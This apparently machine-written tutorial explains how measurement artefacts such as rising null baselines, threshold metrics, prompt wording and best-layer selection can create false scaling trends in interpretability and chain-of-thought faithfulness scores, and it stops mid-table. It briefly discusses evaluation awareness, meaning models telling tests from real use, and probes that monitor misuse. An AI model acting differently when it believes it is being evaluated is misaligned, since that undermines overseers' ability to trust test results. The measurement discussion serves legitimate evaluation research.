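# How to tell whether a scaling trend in an interpretability or faithfulness metric comes from the models or from the measurement

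## Background: scaling trends and the measurements behind them

A scaling trend is a systematic change in a score as language models get larger. Researchers usually plot the score against parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model, on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the count by the same factor. The best-known trends concern how well models predict text, and developers use them to choose a model's size and amount of training data before training it. Researchers have since looked for similar trends in interpretability metrics, which measure what goes on inside a model, and in faithfulness metrics, which measure how accurately a stated explanation reflects the process that produced the model's answer.

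Researchers have to build their own measurements for properties like interpretability and faithfulness, and a measurement may behave differently on small and large models. This can produce an instrument-driven trend, in which scores change with model size even though the property being measured does not. Researchers can't distinguish such a trend from a real one by looking at the plot alone.

To see a scaling trend, a researcher needs models that differ in size and little else. A model series, in which one developer trains several sizes of model in a similar way and releases them as a family, comes close. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents an unusually strict series of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Even with this series, a researcher has to decide which parameters to count when plotting model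 size. *Pythia* recommends leaving out those that convert between words and vectors. By that count, the smallest model has 19 million parameters and the largest is about 600 times its size, compared with about 170 times going by the official names.

People use scaling trends to make decisions about models they have not yet examined. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that larger models mostly reason less faithfully, and suggested choosing a smaller model where faithful explanations matter, as in medicine. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, and offered the trend as a way to forecast the behaviour of larger models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian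 and Rabusseau, 2026) took that trend as a premise, describing evaluation awareness as unlikely to recede because it appears to grow with model size. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) aims to let safety teams know how well a monitoring tool will work on a larger model before anyone collects data for it. Such decisions go wrong if the trend comes from the measurement rather than the models. For example, a hospital that chose a weaker model for its explanations would lose accuracy without getting more faithful explanations.

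### Three kinds of measurement

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. One way to test its faithfulness is to alter it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues use a multiple-choice question about the imaginary Huhulians, 30% of whom own a television. Of those owners, 24% have at least four, and the model must find the share of all Huhulians who do. It multiplies the two figures, gets 7.2% and picks the matching option. The researchers then cut the reasoning short after each sentence and ask for the answer again. In another version, they replace one sentence with a mistaken one that uses 20% instead of 24%, and let the model continue. It gets 6%, which is not among the options, and picks 4.67%. A changed answer suggests that the model was using the text, while an unchanged one suggests that the conclusion was settled before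 the reasoning began. The version that takes the least compute removes the chain of thought altogether and measures the same-answer rate, which is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without it. Some studies use this rate as a measure of unfaithfulness. The measure is indirect because, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can observe the model's real reasoning directly to check the rate against it.

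Other measurements are taken inside the model. Text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers (activations), called an activation vector, for every token (a word or part of a word). The length of this vector is the model's width. The smallest Pythia model has 6 layers and a width of 512, and the largest has 36 layers and a width of 5,120. Width tends to grow with model size, but not always. For example, the Pythia models with 1.0 and 1.4 billion parameters have the same width but different numbers of layers.

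A probe is a small classifier, or a single direction, that researchers use to read a property from a model's activations. Wu and Wei train probes on pairs of true and false statements that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with the Marine Corps instead. Their simpler probe takes the activation vector at the statement's last token and fits one weight to each component. The weighted sum is the statement's score. This probe has 3,584 weights on a model with 7 billion parameters, and more on a wider model. Heidari and colleagues compute a direction without fitting any weights. They use sixteen pairs of prompts, in which one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator, and subtract the average activation vector of the second group from that of the first. They scale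 the difference to length one to get a direction *v*. A new prompt with activation vector *a* gets the score *a* · *v*, its position along that direction. Probes take little extra compute to run, because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google uses to catch attempted misuse of its Gemini models.

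The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three positive examples score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The positive example scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe separates the examples but tends to score the negative ones higher.

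Researchers also compare the representations of two models, meaning the vectors each model assigns to the same inputs. These vectors cannot be compared entry by entry, because the models may differ in width and the twelfth number in one has no special relation to the twelfth number in the other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compare nearest neighbours instead. They give images from Wikipedia to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then find each image's nearest images and each caption's nearest captions. Suppose they keep ten neighbours for a photograph of a lighthouse and ten for its caption. If four of the ten neighbouring images have captions among the ten neighbouring captions, the pair scores 0.4. The alignment of the two models is the average score over all pairs.

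### What goes into a reading

All of these procedures end in a number for each model, or each pair of models. A simple equation helps to keep track of what the number contains:

observed score = *f*(true property) + baseline(size) + noise(size)

*f* is the scale on which the metric measures the property. The baseline is the amount the metric adds when there is nothing to find, and the noise is random error that averages to zero. The baseline and the noise may both depend on model size.

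Psychologists have used similar equations to this one for about a century. Classical test theory treats an exam result as a true score plus random error. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue that random error is not enough for language models, whose scores also shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context, and they add a term for each. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) write the observed score as a bias, plus the true trait times a "loading", plus noise. The loading is how much the score changes when the trait changes by one unit. Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, which means that at any given level of the trait, every group has the same distribution of scores. Sühr and colleagues warn that researchers cannot assume this holds between language models. In a scaling trend, the groups are the model sizes, and any trend caused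 by the instrument is a failure of invariance between them.

The scale *f* cannot by itself create a trend in a constant property, since a constant input gives a constant output, but it can change the shape of a real trend. Much of the debate over "emergent" abilities in large models was about this effect. If a probe's error, defined as 1 − AUROC, halves at each step from 0.20 to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025, its AUROC goes from 0.80 to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.975, and the same steady progress looks like a plateau. A nonlinear scale can also turn a change in noise into a trend. Chaudhary and colleagues plot the absolute distance of AUROC from 0.5, so that a probe with an AUROC below 0.5 still gets credit. Suppose a probe has learned nothing at any model size, and its readings are normally distributed around 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the average distance is about 0.016. With a standard deviation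 of 0.06, it is about 0.048, so the score triples only because the readings are noisier. Reporting only a model's best layer has a similar effect, since the maximum of many noisy readings tends to rise with their number and larger models usually have more layers.

A metric's null baseline is the score it gives when the property it measures is absent by construction, and a researcher can often measure it directly. If the baseline rises while the property stays constant, the score rises too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) makes this point about comparisons between models. Two unrelated representations generally have a similarity above zero, and how far above can depend on width.

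Sometimes the metric responds to a second quantity that also grows with model size, usually accuracy. Suppose a model answers a five-option question twice, once with its chain of thought and once without, and the two answers are independent. Each is right with probability *p*, and wrong answers spread evenly over the other four options. The two answers then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)²/4, which is 0.21 for a weak model with *p* = 0.3 and 0.81 for a strong one with *p* = 0.9. The same-answer rate almost quadruples, although nothing in the calculation depends on how either model uses its reasoning. This case is hard to interpret because a model that already knows the answer may really be ignoring its chain of thought, so that accuracy and unfaithfulness rise together.

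A trend can also depend on choices that the method leaves open. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, points out that the standard probe for evaluation awareness needs prompts that announce an evaluation, and that the method doesn't specify their wording. Changing the wording can change the slope unless it shifts every model's score by the same amount. Suppose one wording gives a small model 0.60 and a large one 0.70, and another gives them 0.70 and 0.60. The average over the two wordings shows no trend, but a researcher who tried only one would report a rising or falling trend, depending on the wording. Adding more test questions under the same wording would only make the estimate of the wrong slope more precise.

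Finally, the range of possible scores may differ between models, which in Sühr and colleagues' terms is a difference in loading. Suppose a small model picks option A on 80% of questions regardless of the prompt, and a larger model does so on only 10%. Removing the chain of thought can then change at most 20% of the small model's answers and 90% of the larger model's. If both models depend on their reasoning for half of the answers that can change, the measured effect is 0.10 for the small model and 0.45 for the larger one.

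### A worked example

This example uses four models, each four times the size of the last. The property's true value is 0.30 in all of them, and the null baseline rises from 0.05 in the smallest to 0.40 in the largest. For simplicity, there is no noise and *f* leaves the property unchanged.

| Parameters | True property | Null baseline | Score if the baseline adds to the property | Score if chance fills in only what the property leaves |
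|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.335 |
| 4 billion | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| 16 billion | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.489 |
| 64 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.580 |

The score in the fourth column doubles from 0.35 to 0.70, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size is 0.998, so a plot of the four points would look convincing. But measuring the null baseline and subtracting it would leave a constant 0.30 across all four sizes.

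The last column shows a case where subtracting the baseline fails. Here the baseline works like lucky guessing, which helps only on items the model would otherwise miss, so the score is 0.30 plus 0.70 times the baseline. Subtracting the baseline gives 0.285, 0.255, 0.219 and 0.180, a decline that is as false as the original rise. Dividing these results by one minus the baseline gives the correct value of 0.30 at every size. A researcher therefore needs some idea of both how large the baseline is and how it enters the score.

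The easiest check, redrawing the trend on another scale, comes first. The second is to measure the null baseline at every model size and, for probes, to control for differences in model width. The next steps are to vary the prompts and other open choices in the measurement, test whether a faithfulness score is tracking accuracy, and examine who judged the cases and which cases were counted in the rate. The final check is whether the score has the same range and meaning at every size. Any remaining slope is worth interpreting as evidence about the models only after these checks.

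## Checking whether the metric's scale creates the shape of the curve

The first check is to plot the scores, or the raw outputs behind them, on another scale and see whether the trend keeps its shape. This requires no new models and often no new data. The best-studied case is the debate over emergent abilities, which concerns models' capabilities rather than their internals. But the same arithmetic applies to any metric with a cut-off or a ceiling, as many interpretability and faithfulness metrics have. For example, the same-answer rate changes only when a model switches to a different option, however much its confidence in the original one has fallen.

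*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot, performance stays near chance over a range of model sizes and then rises well above it. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted either jump, and Wei and colleagues warned that new risks might appear in the same way.

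*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that models improve steadily and that the jumps in their scores come from metrics that give no credit until an answer is completely right.

### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if every token is right, so the model's expected score is *p* to the tenth power.

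| Probability that each token is right | Exact match on ten tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

For a 10-token answer with independent token errors, raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 adds about 11 percentage points of exact match, while the smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.99 adds about 80. The average number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the per-token error over both ranges.

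Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size by assuming that a model's loss per token (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right token) falls smoothly as a power of its parameter count *N*. The loss is (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a constant and α is negative. The probability of a right token is then exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), and accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens is that probability to the power *L*. Accuracy is flat and then steep when plotted against the logarithm of *N*, and a longer answer shifts the curve towards larger models without making it steeper. They acknowledge that tokens are not independent and treat the formula as an approximation.

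A similar effect appears in real results on three-digit addition from Ganguli and colleagues (2022), quoted in Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's (2025) survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If each answer consists of three digits that the model gets right independently, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these scores, or 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. On the original scale, the gain per doubling of model size triples, from about 6 percentage points to 19. On the converted scale, it falls from 19 points to 13. The conversion therefore removes the acceleration, although it is rough because digits depend on each other and some sums have four digits.

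Multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, because a question counts as right only if the right option gets the highest probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model of size *s* has a continuous score *Z* and the benchmark reports only the probability that *Z* exceeds a threshold. Suppose *Z* is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in size. If the smallest model's mean is 3 below the threshold, then five successive models, each ten times larger than the last, pass on 0.1%, 2.3%, 16%, 50% and 84% of the items. The first two models look incapable even though the mean of *Z* rises by the same amount at each step.

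### Evidence that metrics cause jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped sharply as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to get the right answer, and performance improved steadily with size. When they measured accuracy on more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. Part of the flat stretch in the original curves therefore came from test sets too small to include rare successes.

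Their second line of evidence was a survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks where many of the claimed jumps had appeared. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. The researchers scored each possible jump by dividing the gap between a model series' highest and lowest results by the median step between neighbouring sizes. By this score, at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence on any task. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, only 4 of the 39 did, and two of those, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That share depends partly on how many tasks use these two metrics, so changing the metric on a single task is a more direct test. For several tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grade, the researchers switched to the Brier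 score, the squared difference between a model's predicted probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly when scored on single characters, but their scores jumped when every character in a sequence had to be right.

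The vision experiments show that a metric can create a jump by itself, but they can't establish that metrics created the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have some emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had considered exact match as an explanation and found it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA's loss on the right answer improved at sizes where its score was still at chance, which fits the argument about metrics. But on three tasks where models write out an answer, the jump remained under every metric that BIG-Bench provides, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlapping words. Schaeffer and colleagues answer this well with simulations in which BLEU and ROUGE fall steeply when the error per token rises only from 0.05 to 0.10, so a metric can give partial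 credit and still be far from linear. Wei and colleagues also found that, on the tasks with written answers, the loss curve bent at the size where the score took off. This is harder to explain away because loss has no cut-off.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues changed the horizontal axis as well as the metric. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted each copy's performance on 12 benchmarks against its loss on the training text. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed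 gradually.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous metrics on two exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the right option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but they argue that this doesn't show any gain in ability. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option a quarter scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve just because a model becomes less overconfident, even if its answers still don't depend on the questions. Before the threshold, no model did better than 0.75. Du and colleagues make the same objection to the LaMDA result. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, in which case only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform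 guessing on the four tasks plotted. This objection depends on a guess about the normalisation, but a smooth curve on a continuous metric may still consist mostly of changes unrelated to the ability.

Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, not a sudden leap, and it occurs at a particular level of training loss rather than at a fixed model size. The bend may also reflect models learning the multiple-choice format rather than gaining knowledge. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, cite earlier work suggesting that performance on MMLU jumps when models learn that format.

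Zhao and colleagues' own study addresses a different weakness in these plots, which is that each point usually comes from a single training run. They trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed (which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data). The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit ones. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. Following one seed across sizes could produce either a jump or a nearly straight line. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually.

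To test whether exact match was creating the clusters, they replaced it with a continuous metric, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, and the clusters remained. They also found clusters in a language model, Qwen2.5. Instead of training it from scratch, they reset its last attention layer and its output layer, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 different resets for each mixture. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the version with 0.5 billion parameters split into runs near 0% accuracy, which had failed to learn the answer format, and runs at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion version reached about 25% or more. The smaller version's losses also formed more than one cluster (p < 0.001). On this evidence, a jump can be real for each trained model while the probability of getting it changes smoothly with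 size.

Berti and colleagues make three objections to the re-plotted GPT-3 figures. The first is that the curves for edit distance still have irregularities. The second is that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, since an answer of 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is one token away from the right answer, 9724, but wrong by 7,000. This matters less here because Schaeffer and colleagues used edit distance to test whether the error per token falls smoothly, and it is suitable for that purpose. The third is that the plots with extra test data use a logarithmic axis for accuracy, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks no larger than one from 1% to 10%. This objection is partly right. The logarithmic axis shows whether the larger model's score continues the pattern of the smaller ones, but a score that continues the pattern can still be a large practical improvement, which a linear axis would show.

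Berti and colleagues also consider the BIG-Bench survey's cut-off, which they put at an emergence score of 100, too strict. They suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might count too. Their example is a series of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. This is a clear jump, but its emergence score is only 8.5, below even their looser cut-off. This suggests that the formula is unreliable for short model series, and that the count of 5 metrics out of 39 deserves less weight than the tests in which researchers rescored the same outputs with a different metric.

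Both sides now accept that exact match and similar metrics can turn steady improvement into an apparent jump, and that this explains some of the published cases, but they disagree about how many it leaves unexplained. Berti and colleagues cite two studies with different results. Gu and colleagues (2025) found sharp transitions in factual learning that still appear in the loss, while Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. These results are compatible because pooling models from many developers could blur jumps that happen at different model sizes.

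### Shape and direction

Converting a metric to a scale that keeps scores in the same order, such as by squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms, can create a jump in a curve, remove one or flatten the top. But if each model has a single score and those scores fall steadily with model size, they will still fall after any such conversion.

Changing the metric can reverse which of two models has the higher average, because most metrics convert each item before averaging. Suppose a benchmark has two questions with ten-token answers. A small model gets each token right with probability 0.99 on the first question and 0.50 on the second, and a large model does so with probability 0.80 on both. The large model has the higher average accuracy per token, 0.80 to 0.745. But the small model has the higher average exact-match score, 0.45 to 0.11, because it scores 0.90 on the first question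 and almost nothing on the second, while the large model scores 0.11 on each. A plot across sizes could therefore show a rise in per-token accuracy and a decline in exact match. Averaging over training runs carries a similar risk. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better.

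Two metrics can also disagree about the direction of a trend because neither is a conversion of the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) gives an example using scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. The model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on one gene when processing another, give every pair of genes a score, and biologists have used such scores to infer which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov compared the scores with a database of known regulatory links, using three model sizes, three random seeds for each, and samples of 200, 1,000 and 3,000 cells. The trend here is in the amount of data, not model size, but the problem with the metric is the same.

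Kendiukhov computed two metrics from the same attention scores, and as the number of cells grew, F1 fell while AUROC rose. For F1, he kept the 100 highest-scoring targets for each gene (a top-K cut-off), then combined the share of kept links that are real with the share of real links that he kept. F1 fell in all nine combinations of model size and seed from 200 to 1,000 cells (p = 0.002) and in seven of the nine from 1,000 to 3,000, which suggested that more data made the model's attention less informative. AUROC, which uses no cut-off, rose from 0.858 to 0.925 and then to 0.934, and it did not fall in any of the nine runs.

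F1 had almost no room to vary. The data contained 51 known links among about 3.7 million possible pairs. The method keeps 100 targets for each of 1,930 genes, or 193,000 pairs, so catching all 51 links would give an F1 of only about 0.0005. The actual values were around 0.0001, which corresponds to about ten links. The decline in F1 therefore depends on a few links dropping out of the top 100, whereas AUROC depends on how all 51 links rank among all the pairs.

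The fall in F1 may still matter to a biologist who works from the top-100 lists. Those lists became less reproducible with more cells, and for the smallest model the overlap between seeds fell from 0.57 to 0.31. But the claim that attention scores in general get worse with more data does not hold when the metric is changed. In a separate control, Kendiukhov scored pairs of genes by the correlation of their activity instead of by attention. AUROC showed a weak decline within a single cell type that was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), and was stable with a fixed mixture of cell types.

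### Running the check

The check requires the models' raw outputs, because researchers usually can't recover a continuous score from answers marked only right or wrong. For written answers, they can replace accuracy with the number of wrong tokens or the loss per token. For multiple-choice questions, they can use the probability of the right option, but they should compare it with the probabilities of the wrong ones. Wei and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together as models grew, and separated only at the size where accuracy rose. For a same-answer rate, researchers can measure how much the probability of the original answer changes when the chain of thought is removed. They should plot a top-K metric, such as the nearest-neighbour comparison of representations, at several values of K, and also plot a version without a cut-off if one exists. Every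 plot should mark the level that random guessing would reach.

Scores with a ceiling should also be plotted on a scale without one. One option is the logarithm of the error (for a probe, 1 − AUROC). Another is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches both ends of the range: 0.50, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 become 0, 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. A logarithmic scale can make a large practical difference look small, so it is best to show the original scale beside it. If a plateau or jump appears on only one of the two scales, the researcher needs a reason to prefer that scale before drawing conclusions about the models from it. It also helps to plot easy and hard items separately, because *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that pooling them can create a threshold that neither group has.

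Finally, the test set may be too small to measure the ends of the curve. A test of *n* questions cannot measure differences smaller than 1/*n*. The model in the first row of the table above, with an exact-match score of 0.001, will get every question wrong on a 200-question test about 82% of the time. A score of zero on that test is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so the plot should show it as an upper limit, particularly on a logarithmic axis, which cannot show zero.

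The same problem occurs near the ceiling, where the rare events are errors. Suppose one model is wrong on 0.5% of questions and a larger one on 0.1%. On 200 questions, they will both get perfect scores about 30% of the time, and the plot will show a plateau even though the larger model's error rate is five times lower. Telling the models apart reliably takes thousands of questions, or a continuous score for each question.

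## Measuring what the metric reads when there is nothing to find

The second check is to remove the property the metric is meant to detect, score every model again, and see how much of the trend remains. Redrawing the curve can't show whether a steady rise comes from the models, because a rising null baseline looks like a real trend on any scale. Researchers have done this check most thoroughly for the claim that models represent the world more similarly as they grow, and they still disagree about the result.

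### The convergence claim

Huh and colleagues argue that models trained on images and models trained on text should end up with similar representations, since both kinds of data come from the same world. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their reasoning is that few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, and that larger models are more likely to learn the best one.

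Huh and colleagues' main evidence is the nearest-neighbour comparison from the background section. They used 1,024 image-caption pairs and ten neighbours, compared every layer of a vision model with every layer of a language model, and kept the highest score. Better language models aligned better with vision models, but the scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment. The trend also became less conclusive as they widened the comparison from close neighbours to all items.

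Two metrics matter for what follows. The first is their nearest-neighbour score, called mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN). If N_X(*i*) is the set of *k* items closest to item *i* in model X, then

mKNN = average over all items *i* of |N_X(*i*) ∩ N_Y(*i*)| / *k*

The second is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used metric that takes all items into account. Put the first model's activation vectors into a table X, with one row per item and one column per component, and subtract each column's average. Do the same for the second model to get Y. Then

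CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. XᵀY has one entry for each pairing of a component in the first model with a component in the second, and the entry is far from zero if the two vary together across items. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. CKA can also be calculated by listing how similar each model finds every pair of items, including each item paired with itself, and measuring how well the two lists match. It therefore depends on the sizes of the similarities, whereas mKNN depends only on which items are closest.

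### Why wider models score higher by chance

Suppose two models are unrelated, and all their components are independent with variance 1. The true covariance between a component of one and a component of the other is zero, but the covariance measured on *n* items will differ slightly from zero, and its square averages 1/(*n* − 1). CKA adds up these squares, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected total for models of widths *d*x and *d*y is *d*x·*d*y/(*n* − 1). With 1,024 items, this is about 256 for two models of width 512 and about 16,400 for two of width 4,096.

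The denominator also grows with width, but more slowly. For two models of width *d*, it is roughly *d* (from the variances) plus *d*²/*n* (from chance covariances within each model). Dividing the numerator by this sum gives a baseline of about *d*/(*d* + *n*). This formula is a rough approximation for independent Gaussian data and does not come from Gröger and colleagues' paper, which gives only the rate of growth.

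The mKNN baseline does not depend on width. If two models are unrelated, each of an item's ten neighbours in one model has a 10/1,023 chance of being among its ten neighbours in the other, so the expected score is 0.0098. In general, the baseline is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours and *n* items.

| Width of both models | CKA baseline, 1,024 items | CKA baseline, 10,000 items | mKNN baseline, 1,024 items |
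|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

A researcher comparing pairs of increasingly wide models on 1,024 items could therefore see CKA rise from 0.33 to 0.80 even if no two models had anything in common.

Real activations have a smaller baseline because their components are correlated, and most of the variation lies along relatively few directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the items is exactly the geometric mean of the two layers' effective dimensions, divided by *n* − 1. A layer's effective dimension is its squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along its principal directions. A layer that varies equally along 50 directions and not at all along the others has an effective dimension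 of 50, even if its width is 4,096. Two such layers would score only about 0.05 by chance on 1,024 items. For independent Gaussian data, the formula again gives *d*/(*d* + *n*).

Effective dimension differs between layers and model families, so researchers have to measure the chance level instead of calculating it from width. In real vision models, it still tends to rise with width. Gröger and colleagues compared models of different widths in pairs within two families, using the same 1,024 images each time. The score needed to beat chance had a correlation of 0.88 with the pair's total width.

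Width also inflates the scores of models that really are similar. If two models share half of their variance, in the sense that matching components have a correlation of 0.5, their CKA with unlimited data would be 0.25. By the same approximation as before, on 1,024 items it is about 0.50 at width 512 and 0.85 at width 4,096, and Gröger and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 as width grows further. This happens because random vectors in a very wide space are almost perpendicular, so each item resembles only itself in both models, which is enough to make the two lists of similarities match.

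### Why deeper models score higher by chance

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,600 would be about 3.4 above.

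Gröger and colleagues show that, even if the scores aren't independent, the expected maximum over *M* layer pairs is at most μ + *C*σ√(log *M*), where μ and σ are the average and spread of each score when the models are unrelated and *C* is a constant. This bound grows slowly with *M*, and neighbouring layers of a real model resemble each other, which further reduces the inflation from taking the maximum. But choosing the best pair also favours layers with a high baseline, so the effects of depth and width add up. The same concern applies to other studies that report a model's best layer, including some on evaluation awareness.

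To isolate the effect of depth, Gröger and colleagues built pairs of artificial models from random numbers, with 2 to 128 layers in each model. The highest CKA rose with the number of layers even though the models had nothing in common.

### Calibrating with shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by breaking the link between images and captions:

1. Calculate the score exactly as the study will report it. Here that means scoring every pair of layers and taking the maximum.
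2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image gets a random caption as its partner. The activations themselves don't change, so both models keep their width, depth and effective dimension. Only the correspondence between them is gone.
3. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model. Separate shuffles would destroy the resemblance between its layers, and the maximum would behave as if it came from more independent comparisons than it really did.
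4. Score every pair of layers again and take the new maximum. Repeat this with several hundred different shuffles.
5. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones and take the 95th percentile as the threshold. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th lowest of 501 scores.
6. Convert the real score to (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold), and set it to zero if the result is negative.

A score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.15/0.55, or about 0.27, while a perfect score stays at 1. The division is needed for the same reason as in the background section's worked example. For the two models that share half their variance, subtracting the average baseline and rescaling would recover 0.25 at both widths.

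The fourth step has to include the maximum, because when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each layer pair separately and took the maximum afterwards, the scores of their unrelated artificial models still rose with depth. The procedure needs little computing power, since each model processes the data only once. Calibrating linear CKA with 200 shuffles, the minimum they recommend, took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card.

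Researchers can use the same approach for any metric if they can remove the property the metric is meant to measure and leave everything else in place. Control tasks with arbitrary labels do this for probes.

The correction must still detect real similarity, because one that pushed every score to zero would also remove a false trend. To test this, Gröger and colleagues added a shared signal of varying strength to otherwise random representations. Without a signal, the calibrated score was above zero in at most 5% of cases, as intended. The detection rate rose quickly as they strengthened the signal. When they buried a shared signal in noise, raw scores stayed around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

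### What happened to the trend

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, or 204 pairs. They measured how strongly each metric's score correlated with the language model's capability rank.

| Metric | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
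| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

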